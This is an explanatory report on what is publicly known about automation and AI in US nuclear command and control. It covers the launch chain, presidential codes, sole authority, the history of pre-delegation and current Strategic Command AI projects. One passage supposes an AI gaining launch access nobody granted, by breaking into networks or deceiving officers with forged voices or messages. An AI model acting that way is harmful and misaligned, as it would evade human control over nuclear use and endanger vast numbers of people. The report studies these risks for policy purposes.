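# Would an AI be given the nuclear codes? What is publicly known about automation in US, Russian and Chinese nuclear command

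## What it would mean to give an AI the nuclear codes

Every state with nuclear weapons has a system for controlling them, which includes satellites and radars to detect an attack, command posts, procedures, and the cables and radio links that would carry an order to the crews. Military writers call it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The United States and Russia built much of theirs during the Cold War. China's is simpler and has less old hardware to replace. As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence for other work, many people now worry that software could start a nuclear war. The usual reply is that no state would give an AI the nuclear codes.

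Ross Andersen argued in The Atlantic in June 2023 that AI should never have the nuclear codes. A post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, *"Never give AI the Nuclear Codes" Really?* (2023), soon questioned his premise that people would judge better than software when a strike is needed. The digital-rights group EFF also recommends withholding launch capability from computers. Others predict that no AI will be given the codes, and a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), makes the fullest recent case for that. It argues that an AI fit for the job would have to withstand an enemy's tampering with its data, and that there is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. It also argues, above all, that political leaders would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, and that autocrats would be even less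 willing to do so than elected leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, calls the image of ChatGPT with the launch codes a "misleading caricature", since nobody has seriously proposed that a computer should make the decision.

Both works nevertheless describe ways AI could make nuclear war more likely while a person still gives the order. The forecast may well be right while much of the danger remains, depending on what "give" and "codes" mean.

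### From warning to launch

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists those means as facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. For example, a president exercises command when he picks a strike option, while the radar that warned him and the aircraft that relays his order are part of NC3.

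The difference matters when someone proposes a ban. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, complained in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI* that people misstate the aim as "no AI in NC3". He expects AI to be used throughout the warning and detection systems, but wants to keep it out of the decision to use the weapons.

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in the American system. The Pentagon's official list of five NC3 functions includes peacetime work such as planning, training and maintenance, so it is a poor guide to who or what could set off a launch. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2020) gives something closer to a sequence: characterise the attack, bring the president and senior advisers into a conference, send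 the authenticated decision to the forces, and keep control of the forces that survive. The path from warning to launch has six functions when broken into single steps.

1. Detect. Sensors register what may be a missile launch. American infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it along its course.
2. Assess. Staff and computers combine the reports and judge whether an attack is under way. US practice draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).
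3. Decide. The leader confers with advisers and chooses whether to use nuclear weapons, and how.
4. Authenticate. Officers check that the order comes from the person entitled to give it.
5. Transmit. A command post sends the order to the crews. In the United States it takes the form of an emergency action message, a short coded text that travels by several routes in case an attack has cut some of them.
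6. Execute. The crews check that the message is genuine, then prepare and launch the weapons.

Cortino and Murphy expect the official functions to become hard to separate in a real crisis, and the same would surely be true of these six. Distinguishing them is still useful because a machine can take over one without taking over the others. Computers have long done much of the detecting and transmitting.

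The whole chain has to meet two competing demands. Positive control is the assurance that the weapons work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and negative control is the assurance that nobody uses them by accident or without permission. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reproduces a table that sorts common measures under these headings. The negative controls include locks on the weapons and the rule that two people must act together. The positive controls include hardened radio links, mobile command posts and a fully automated launch system. Automating a launch would help make retaliation certain, a goal every nuclear state takes seriously, but it would weaken the safeguards against a mistaken launch.

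### What the codes do

In everyday speech, "the nuclear codes" means the power to launch nuclear weapons, but the real codes have narrower functions. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* mentions that whenever a president behaves alarmingly, people on social media tend to remind everyone that "this is the guy with the nuclear codes".

The American president carries a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", with codes unique to him. According to the Congressional Research Service, he would use them to identify himself to officers at the Pentagon before giving an order. The "football", the briefcase that is taken everywhere with him, contains no button, and the Nuclear Museum stresses that he cannot launch a strike from it. He authorises an attack, which the military then carries out.

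Crews rely on different codes. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis described them in Arms Control Wonk's *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (2010), drawing on a journalist's account of life aboard a Trident missile submarine. A machine at the National Security Agency stamps the same random string of letters and numbers on two plastic cards and seals each in foil, so that no human sees it. One card goes to the submarine and the other to Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces. To order a launch, Strategic Command would open its card and copy the string into the message, and officers on the submarine would open theirs and compare the two strings. Separate codes, which the president does not hold, unlock the weapons themselves through devices including electronic locks known as permissive action links.

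An AI with the president's codes could use them to pass for the president at one step, authentication. It would still need a line to the Pentagon, officers who believed it was the president, and crews who obeyed. The codes also don't fully prevent a strike without the president. Lewis points out that a group of senior officials could in practice order one, although they would be exceeding their authority. Launch authority is the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons, which is different from the technical ability to launch them.

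States can change who is able to launch. At the end of the Cold War, an American review committee recommended that Strategic Command hold the combination to a safe aboard each Trident submarine. Until then, the captain had been able to open the safe. The change slightly reduced positive control, since a captain cut off from his superiors might no longer be able to fire, but it increased negative control.

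### Four ways an AI could matter

Three ideas from nuclear strategy explain why a state might want a machine involved in the decision to launch. Launch on warning means launching after sensors detect an incoming attack but before the first warhead lands. This would save missiles in fixed silos from destruction, but a false alarm could start a war. A decapitation strike is meant to kill a state's leaders or cut the communication links they need to order retaliation. One defence against it is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions, such as the leaders' own deaths.

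Taken literally, giving an AI the nuclear codes would mean giving it formal launch authority. A state would treat an order from the software as valid, just as American crews now treat an order from the president. The argument from political self-regard in AI Frontiers is persuasive here, because a leader who is alive and in touch with his forces gains little by handing over the decision.

A leader who is reluctant to share power might still accept a conditional trigger, a mechanism set up in advance that transfers launch authority or sends the launch order once certain conditions are met. Analysts usually cite Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after a decapitation strike. Since the trigger would operate only if the leader were dead or out of reach, he would give up no power while he could still decide. It may even appeal to him as an alternative to trusting his generals with launch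 authority in advance.

AI could also influence a decision that a human formally makes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an extreme case in which software processes all the satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a confident recommendation, with no other person involved. The leader still decides, but has only the information the system supplied. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. Shanahan worries more about AI outside the nuclear system, in intelligence analysis or conventional targeting, because leaders may not know that it has affected the information they receive.

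Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that faster and better warning might give a president more time, and that the decision would remain political. AI Frontiers is confident that no leader would follow a machine's advice against his own judgement. That may be so, but a president who sees only one assessment, with minutes to decide, has little basis for rejecting it.

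Lastly, an AI could gain access that nobody granted, either by breaking into a network or by deceiving people in the chain of command with a forged voice or message. EFF mentions both possibilities. A government's refusal to hand over the codes would prevent neither. Congress has ordered an independent review of how cyber attacks might lead to the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which shows concern but is not evidence of a known case. Manual checks offer some protection. Lewis argues that officers compare the submarine codes by eye because a code stored in a computer would be open to hackers. However, people who check codes by eye can still be deceived.

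### The loop, and what counts as AI

Governments usually describe human control by a person's place in "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and performs it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. On a Trident submarine, for example, nothing launches until officers have checked the launch order and acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a ship's air-defence gun in automatic mode. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops the individual action. Sea mines that explode when a hull passes over them have worked this way for generations.

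These definitions come from debates about conventional weapons and fit nuclear command only loosely. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds that states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. The loop clearly includes the launch decision, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that it is unclear whether it also includes the assessment of warning data. The term is just as vague once the order has been given. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a single strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find their own targets, so a person is in the loop for the order but not for each strike. He adds that the United States has no nuclear delivery system of that kind.

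Automation also does not imply AI in the current sense. In rule-based automation, programmers write the instructions, such as to sound an alarm when two named sensors report a launch, and an engineer can at least in principle trace the path from input to output. During training, a machine-learning program instead adjusts a vast number of internal values until they capture patterns in its data, and people generally cannot translate those values into rules that make sense. Early nuclear systems used rule-based automation without machine learning. By the late 1950s, the United States was running SAGE, an air-defence system that used one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.

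Evidence that a state automated part of its nuclear command during the Cold War is thus not evidence that it uses AI. But that is not much comfort, because, as Vaddi remarks, the United States could long ago have fed a war plan into a computer and left the rest to the machine without AI. Machine learning lets software attempt more tasks, such as finding a pattern in messy sensor data, but it also introduces errors that are harder to foresee and explain.

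### What outsiders can know

All these systems are secret, some more than others. In the United States, Congress holds public hearings, the executive publishes reviews of nuclear policy, and researchers can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Knowledge of the Russian system relies on what its designers said later, and knowledge of the Chinese system relies on inference by outsiders. Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* describes outside researchers' claims as "necessarily modest" because of this secrecy.

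Experts disagree even about the American record. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 had already begun. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Saltini and colleagues based their view partly on Strategic Command's stated plans and partly on work that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing with the US nuclear weapons programme. The plans are relevant, but the companies' work is weaker support, because research or testing in the weapons programme is very different from using software in a warning centre.

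An official text can show what a government has ordered or claimed to believe. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a Strategic Command instruction of June 2020 that the institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction defines a measure of positive control as the probability that crews receive a valid emergency action message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The US military therefore treats the reliability of its people and procedures as a number to test. The definition does not show how those people and procedures would perform in a nuclear war, or what software produced the warning.

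Memoirs give more inside detail but are less precise. General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, wrote that the president's codes went missing for months around 2000, and that retaliation would have been impossible without them. Robert Patterson, a military aide to Clinton, told a similar story but dated it to January 1998. Lewis suspects that one man heard the story second-hand or the other misremembered the date. He also rejects Shelton's claim that retaliation would have been impossible, because Strategic Command can launch without the president's card. An insider's recollection is decent evidence that something of the sort happened, but poorer evidence of when it happened or how the rest of the system would have responded.

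Satellite images can show missile silos, submarines under construction and the traces of missile tests, but not code. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* expresses doubt that even on-site inspectors would learn much, because they would have to read the program actually running, and its owner could disguise its purpose.

Experiments that put people or AI models into an invented crisis and record what they do can reveal tendencies that no archive contains, but the results depend heavily on the design. Vaddi gives the example of a war game about restoring peace after a nuclear strike. The organisers need somebody to use a nuclear weapon before the part they care about can begin, so the number of launches in that game doesn't show how readily real leaders would order one.

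## United States: the launch procedure in official documents

An American nuclear launch could begin after sensors report an attack or on the president's own initiative. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, told a Senate hearing in 2017 that in some scenarios the military wakes up the president, and in others the president wakes up the military. If sensors have reported an attack, the president has minutes to decide. The warning system plays no part in a launch the president initiates. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to an order to do so apart from the laws of armed conflict.

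Most of the public record concerns an incoming attack, because Cold War planners built the system to respond to one. Machines also do the most in that scenario before a person has to decide. The Congressional Research Service covers the procedure in two short primers, and, like outside analysts, it relies heavily on the Pentagon's Nuclear Matters Handbook. The fullest recent account is *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), by a former Pentagon adviser on space policy. It follows an imagined Russian first strike through the American system, from the first sensor reading to the missile crews.

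### Detecting and assessing an attack

The first sign of an attack would probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites that watch for the heat of rocket motors. The Air Force began deploying them in 2011 to replace a design from the 1970s. The Space Force now runs them and is working on their successors. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the current satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" because the country depends on a handful of them. The January 2026 update of the Congressional Research Service's NC3 primer describes plans for many more satellites in low and medium orbits.

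Ground radars are the other main means of detecting missiles. Sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest routes over the Arctic, while radars in Massachusetts and California cover launches from submarines off the coasts. The military has closed two more radars, in Texas and Georgia, that faced south, and Hays reports that analysts see an exploitable gap in that direction. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the earth in orbit and could approach from the south. Separate sensors, most of them aboard GPS satellites, detect nuclear explosions.

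The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collects all this and helps officers judge whether an attack is under way. It relies on two independent kinds of sensor detecting the same event, which specialists call dual phenomenology. A fault in an infrared satellite is unlikely to produce a matching track on a radar, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than either alone. The Pentagon issued guidance to this effect after false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

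The rule governs how confident officers can be in their assessment. Nothing in the public accounts makes agreement between sensors a legal condition of a launch, and the president would have the authority to act on one source, or on none. Hays writes that infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. An attack from the south might appear on the satellites but not on the large radars, and officers would then have to advise him on weaker evidence.

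During the Cold War, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, assessed sensor data to warn of an attack, while Strategic Air Command would have carried out a nuclear strike. Hays thinks this division reduced the risk of an automatic or accidental launch, because no single headquarters both raised the alarm and fired the weapons. Strategic Command has since taken over the nuclear mission, and the Congressional Research Service lists both nuclear operations and missile threat assessment among the command's tasks. Warning and attack may therefore be less separate now, although a list of tasks doesn't show how NORAD and Strategic Command share the work.

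### The conference and the president's choice

If the data look serious, officers connect the relevant officials on secure lines. Hays describes three stages. A first conference assesses the warning. If the evidence becomes stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the command centre at the Pentagon. An execution conference then oversees the sending of any order. Each conference follows a script so that participants pass on the essential facts, record decisions and complete the required checks. The stages also let officers stop before the process is complete. During the 1979 false alarm, they held only the first conference.

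The president can take part from a bunker under the White House, from Air Force One, or from an E-4B, a Boeing 747 that the Air Force has converted into a flying command post. Officers tell him what they think is happening and explain his options. He can choose one, ask for something else or wait.

Planners will have written most of those options years earlier. The Federation of American Scientists describes the process using interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former planner for the Joint Chiefs. The process starts with a classified document in which the president sets out what he wants nuclear forces to achieve. Kehler paraphrased it as "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things." The secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn this into more detailed guidance, which military planners use to select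 targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the options against the laws of armed conflict. The finished set goes into the "Black Book", which is always kept near the president, and planners keep revising it as the targets change.

Strategic Command can also prepare a new option during a crisis if there is time. In a sudden attack there probably would not be, so the president would have to choose from options prepared in advance. He could choose freely among them, but whoever or whatever shaped them would already have influenced the result.

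Once he has chosen, the president identifies himself with the codes on his card, and officers at the Pentagon check them.

### From the order to the weapons

The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, then puts the order into an emergency action message. It goes out by several routes at once, including ultra-high-frequency radio, jam-resistant satellites and very-low-frequency radio. Very-low-frequency signals penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive them without surfacing, which would give away their position. The Navy's E-6B aircraft transmit these signals from long trailing wire antennas.

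Crews check the message against the sealed codes they hold. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to confirm the order independently and act on it together. Under split knowledge, no individual has enough information to complete the critical steps alone. Most American nuclear weapons also have locks called permissive action links. Hays points out that the designers meant these locks to slow the process and leave time for human oversight, which is the opposite of what engineers usually want from automation.

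Bombers can still turn back after taking off, but nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

The table lists who does what at each step, as far as public accounts show. It separates the conference from the decision because machines contribute differently to each.

| Step | What machines do | What people do | Could a machine now carry the process forward alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
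| Detect | Satellites and radars register a launch and track the missile | Military crews operate the sensors | Yes, as far as an alert, which launches nothing |
| Assess | Computers combine data from different sensors | Officers judge whether an attack is under way | No public sign of it, but officers depend on what the computers show them |
| Confer | Secure networks connect the participants | Commanders brief the president | No |
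| Decide | Computers and displays supply the warning picture | The president chooses an option or waits | No |
| Authenticate | Secure lines carry the president's codes | Officers check that the codes are his | No, unless it deceived the officers |
| Transmit | Radios, satellites and aircraft relay the message | Officers compose and authenticate the message | Only the relaying, after officers have issued a message |
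| Execute | Electronic locks accept or reject a code; missiles guide themselves after launch | Two people verify the order and act together | No public sign of it before launch |

The entries in the last column are based on descriptions of procedure. No outsider has inspected the equipment, and a procedure can require a human action that the hardware does not strictly need. For example, besides relaying messages to submarines, the E-6B carries an Airborne Launch Control System, which lets its crew send launch commands to missiles in their silos if the ground control centres are out of action. The missiles must therefore be able to accept launch commands from elsewhere. People remain at that step because the military gives the equipment and codes to crews who work under the two-person rule. A government that wanted to replace those crews with a machine would have to rewrite the rules and rebuild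 some of the equipment, but it would not need a new kind of missile.

Even under this procedure, if the sensors and the computers that combine their data produced a convincing false warning of an attack, every person further along could follow the procedure correctly and still launch by mistake. The later human checks confirm that the order came from the president, but they do not test whether he had good reason to give it.

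### How many minutes are left

Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that time. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and at only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Warning time is slightly shorter than flight time because it starts only when a sensor detects the missile.

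To launch before the first warheads land, the United States would have to complete every step within the incoming missiles' flight time. The president's time to decide is what remains after subtracting the time needed to detect and assess the attack, reach him, authenticate his order, send it and launch. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put this at less than 10 minutes. It doesn't name them or explain how they reached the figure, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. No official measurement is public.

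If the decision gets 10 minutes of a 30-minute flight, everything else takes 20 minutes. For illustration, we assume that half of those 20 minutes go to the work before the decision and half to the work after it. The table applies the same assumption to an attack from a nearby submarine, first with the military working at the same speed and then twice as fast.

| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Nearby submarine, same working speed | Nearby submarine, twice the working speed |
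|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Detect, assess and reach the president | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Authenticate, transmit and launch | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Time for the decision | 10 | None (5 minutes short) | 5 |

In the first column, the president joins the call at minute 10 and must absorb the assessment, hear the options and choose by minute 20. If he needs four minutes to wake up or reach a secure line, he has six minutes left. In the second column, the warheads land before the crews could launch, even if he answered instantly. The real timings may well differ, and some steps can overlap, but any reasonable split gives a president very little time to question the sensor data.

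The deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the attack arrives. American submarines at sea would probably survive it, and bombers can leave their bases earlier in a crisis, so he could wait for better information and still retaliate. By waiting, he would risk losing silo-based missiles and the command system.

Analysts disagree about how reassuring this is. Critics of prompt launch cite several false warnings that the United States received during the Cold War, and argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for clearer evidence. Defenders reply that a president can already choose to wait, that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, and that keeping both options strengthens deterrence. Who is right depends on how a particular person would behave in those few minutes, which cannot be determined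 from documents. The defenders' case is stronger in a calm period than in the sort of crisis Hays imagines, with diplomacy over, Russian forces on alert and cyber attacks under way, because in such a crisis everyone would already expect an attack and a false alarm would be easier to believe.

### The president's sole authority

The president alone can order the use of any of the nearly four thousand nuclear weapons in the American stockpile. He does not have to consult anyone, and neither his military commanders nor Congress can overrule him.

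Truman did not have this degree of control at first. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff, General George Marshall, approved the July 1945 directive to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". The day after the second bomb fell on Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". In 1946 the Atomic Energy Act transferred the weapons from army custody to a civilian commission, and in 1948 the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to use them in war to the president.

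The weapons had no locks in those years, so anyone who had one could set it off. Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the purpose of sole authority has since reversed. Truman wanted it to restrain the military, whereas the usual argument for it now is that one person can order retaliation quickly. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

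The legal basis for the president's authority to order a nuclear launch is not very explicit. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists attributes it largely to policy tradition, with the constitutional role usually cited as legal support. President Kennedy saw no logical reason why the decision should be his, and said in 1962 that "History had given him this power." The Pentagon reaffirmed the arrangement in a report to Congress in 2024. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict first use, or to require the secretary of defence to notify Congress before carrying out certain orders. Even advocates of a larger role for Congress accept that there would be no time to consult it during a nuclear attack.

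Other officials advise the president, and check and transmit the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear order but not in the chain of command. He would join the conference to help authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its consequences. Hays at one point says the secretary of defence shares the ultimate legal authority, when describing the National Command Authority, an older term that covered both the president and the secretary. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 2024 report, the Congressional Research Service's account and Hays's own opening description of the president as the sole authority. The better reading is that the secretary takes part but has no veto.

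Officers must obey lawful orders and may refuse unlawful ones. A strike could be unlawful if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or failed to distinguish military targets from civilians. The Congressional Research Service, citing Kehler, expects such doubts to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to refusal. That is probably right when the president proposes a strike unprompted and there is time to talk. During an incoming attack, officers would have only minutes to consider an option that lawyers had already approved.

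Allies have no veto either. Truman refused to promise Britain that he would consult it before using the bomb. Eisenhower agreed to procedures for joint decisions about weapons based in Britain, but only as circumstances allowed. In 1962 the United States told its NATO allies that it would consult them "if time permits".

### When presidents gave the authority away in advance

Even under sole authority, presidents have sometimes let commanders use nuclear weapons without a direct order. In the 1950s the United States had little early warning and no efficient way to get an order from the White House to its forces. Eisenhower worried that a commander might see bombers approaching on radar and be unable to reach Washington. In April 1956 he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against enemy bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 went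 further, letting certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or means to contact him.

Eisenhower helped draft the instructions and tried to keep the conditions tight. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might begin a "thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place.

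The Federation of American Scientists, relying on declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, reports that standing orders codenamed Furtherance were in force from 1957 to 1968. They called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing them. Johnson's revisions told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only, which suggests that the earlier orders had not clearly ruled out a nuclear response to one. Later amendments aimed to remove the automatic elements.

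"Automatic" here described what commanders had to do. Nothing in the Federation's account suggests that a machine would have sent the order. Furtherance was still a conditional trigger, operated by people. Leaders set the conditions in peacetime, and the death or disappearance of one man during an attack would have met them.

This history weakens the claim in AI Frontiers that political leaders would never surrender so important a decision. Three elected presidents accepted arrangements that gave part of it to senior officers in case the president was dead or out of reach. But an officer can notice that a situation makes no sense and hold back. The precedent therefore shows that a democracy may accept launch conditions fixed in advance, but it is much weaker evidence that one would accept a system that could launch without a person.

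Successive governments cut back the delegated powers. The last formal delegation appears to have lapsed in 1992. It had allowed the commander of NORAD to use low-yield weapons in defence of American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Submarine crews kept the technical ability to launch without outside contact until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded controls to its submarine missiles. Kehler attributed the cutbacks to a gradual recognition that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

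Better equipment helped make the change possible. Once satellites and radars could give warning, and several independent links could carry an order, a president had less need to delegate his authority in advance. If new weapons shortened the warning time or threatened the links, the old argument for delegation might regain some of its force.

### What the Pentagon keeps secret

It is uncertain whether the delegated powers are entirely gone. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that presidents eliminated them completely, but acknowledges that the details remain heavily classified. Hays, however, writes that if the command centres on the ground were lost, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post, with a battle staff of about 20, could direct nuclear operations under classified procedures for passing on command authority. This may mean only that the officer would carry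 out the orders of whoever had legally succeeded the president, or it may mean something closer to the old delegation. Hays cites a book from 1985 and a planning document from 2001, so the present rules could differ from both. He finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything like the British prime minister's sealed letters, which tell captains what to do if all contact with home is lost.

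The government is deliberately vague about when it would retaliate. It could launch on warning, wait for the first nuclear explosions on American or allied soil, or ride out the whole attack and then decide. According to Hays, American plans contain elements of all three, and officials believe the uncertainty discourages a surprise strike. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first explosions, while the Congressional Research Service uses the phrase for a prompt launch before most of the incoming warheads have gone off. The balance among the three options matters for automation because a country that expected to ride out an attack would have little reason to speed up its warning and decision systems, and a false alarm would be less dangerous to it.

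The directives the Pentagon uses to certify equipment for nuclear command are also secret. Certification is a formal process meant to ensure that a system works exactly as intended, even under attack, and introduces no error or ambiguity into the chain. The infrared warning satellites, the jam-resistant communications satellites and the sensors that detect nuclear explosions have all passed it. The newer, more numerous satellites may contribute warning data without certification, and Hays writes that they are being deployed before it is settled how officers should weigh that data. He raises the same question about machine learning. Outsiders cannot tell whether the directives would exclude software whose mistakes its own makers cannot predict, or what tests such software would have to pass.

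Officials release very little about the current permissive action links or the precise definitions of alert levels. Hays refers readers to a 2015 Pentagon guide for the handling of emergency action messages, because earlier editions of the Nuclear Matters Handbook contained more detail than the present one.

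## United States: where AI is being added, from testimony, contracts and press reports

American commanders say they want AI in nuclear command and control. As head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays, who quotes the passage in full, sees it as a sign of growing momentum. Cotton said he needed data scientists and AI platforms that could handle material at several classification levels. He also spoke of a chance to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that the architecture contained little of either.

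Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warnings and advice that reach the president before the decision. Cotton did not explain what the human would have to check at that stage.

Other officers have described more specific jobs for AI. Several spoke on a panel at a 2025 Air & Space Forces Association symposium, which TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) covered. Some of these jobs have funding or a development project, while others are ideas that a general mentioned at a public event.

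### Combining and checking warning data

Early-warning systems already use semi-automated software to detect and track missiles, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes two projects that would go further. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software estimates whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project shows that the officers who would brief a president now depend on such software.

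Agahi also mentions researchers' proposals to use software to compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or to look for odd sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. The second idea is attractive because technical faults have caused several false alarms.

If a program that filters missile tracks discards a real missile, the president loses some of the few minutes he has, and if it accepts a false one, officers may begin the series of conferences that leads to him. Agahi adds that software may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

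Combining the data creates a further problem, because the American safeguard against false alarms relies on two independent kinds of sensor. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites and the radars each have a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a nonexistent attack in a given month. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both do so in the same month is one in a million. But if a single program processes both streams of data, and each month has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly showing an attack confirmed by both, the risk of a false alarm that looks confirmed rises to about one in 10,000. That is roughly a hundred times higher, even though the program is more reliable than either sensor. Officers could avoid this by keeping a separate view of each sensor's data, provided they had time to look at it.

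Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, told the 2025 panel that a human must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data. But he said that if the data were corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output was right. An officer who sees only the output would be unable to tell either.

### Planning and comparing options

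Cotton has been most concrete about using AI for planning. In October 2024 he said that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later, in remarks quoted by TWZ, he said that if the president asked for something new, he would have to promise an answer in a couple of hours, and that he would much rather promise options in a couple of minutes. He wanted AI to help sort reconnaissance data, much of which would otherwise go to waste, and to keep track of the state of his forces. He denied that his headquarters had, or ever would have, anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

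Job advertisements suggest that contractors are working on related problems. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, found that General Dynamics was seeking an engineer to use AI to simplify command and control at Strategic Command. Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher at the command's Nebraska headquarters to bring AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. A smaller firm, DEFCON AI, wanted someone who knew the command's programmes well enough to help simulate its decisions. The advertisements indicate that somebody is paying for this work, but not that any of the resulting software has entered service.

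A planning tool can affect which weapons the president considers firing, even though it cannot fire them itself. If its record of the forces is out of date, it may offer an option that crews cannot carry out. If it underestimates how many civilians a strike would kill, the president may choose an option he would otherwise have rejected. Planners and lawyers spend years on the options in the Black Book, and nobody could review an option as thoroughly if software had produced it two minutes earlier.

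In a slow crisis, the staff could use the time they saved to check the result. A sudden attack is more worrying, because commanders could then offer the president new options that nobody had time to review.

### Routing messages, defending networks and predicting repairs

Neuman also suggested that AI could choose the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the crews. He expects signals to travel in so many directions that a human operator could not tell which links an enemy had compromised. He said he "would envision" this use, and described no existing system or contract.

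An error here would mainly threaten positive control. If a program sent an order by the one route it judged best, instead of by several at once, a wrong choice could delay or lose the order. The program could not start a war by itself, because crews would still check the message against their sealed codes. But losing an order to recall bombers could be as disastrous as sending them by mistake.

Network defence seems to be further along. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote a 2024 article on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that work to add AI to NC3 cybersecurity was continuing. They did not say whether crews were using the results. Defensive software can miss an intruder or lock out a legitimate user, which in a crisis might cut a commander off from the conference. If the software suddenly shut down part of the network, officers might also suspect that an enemy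 was preparing a decapitation strike.

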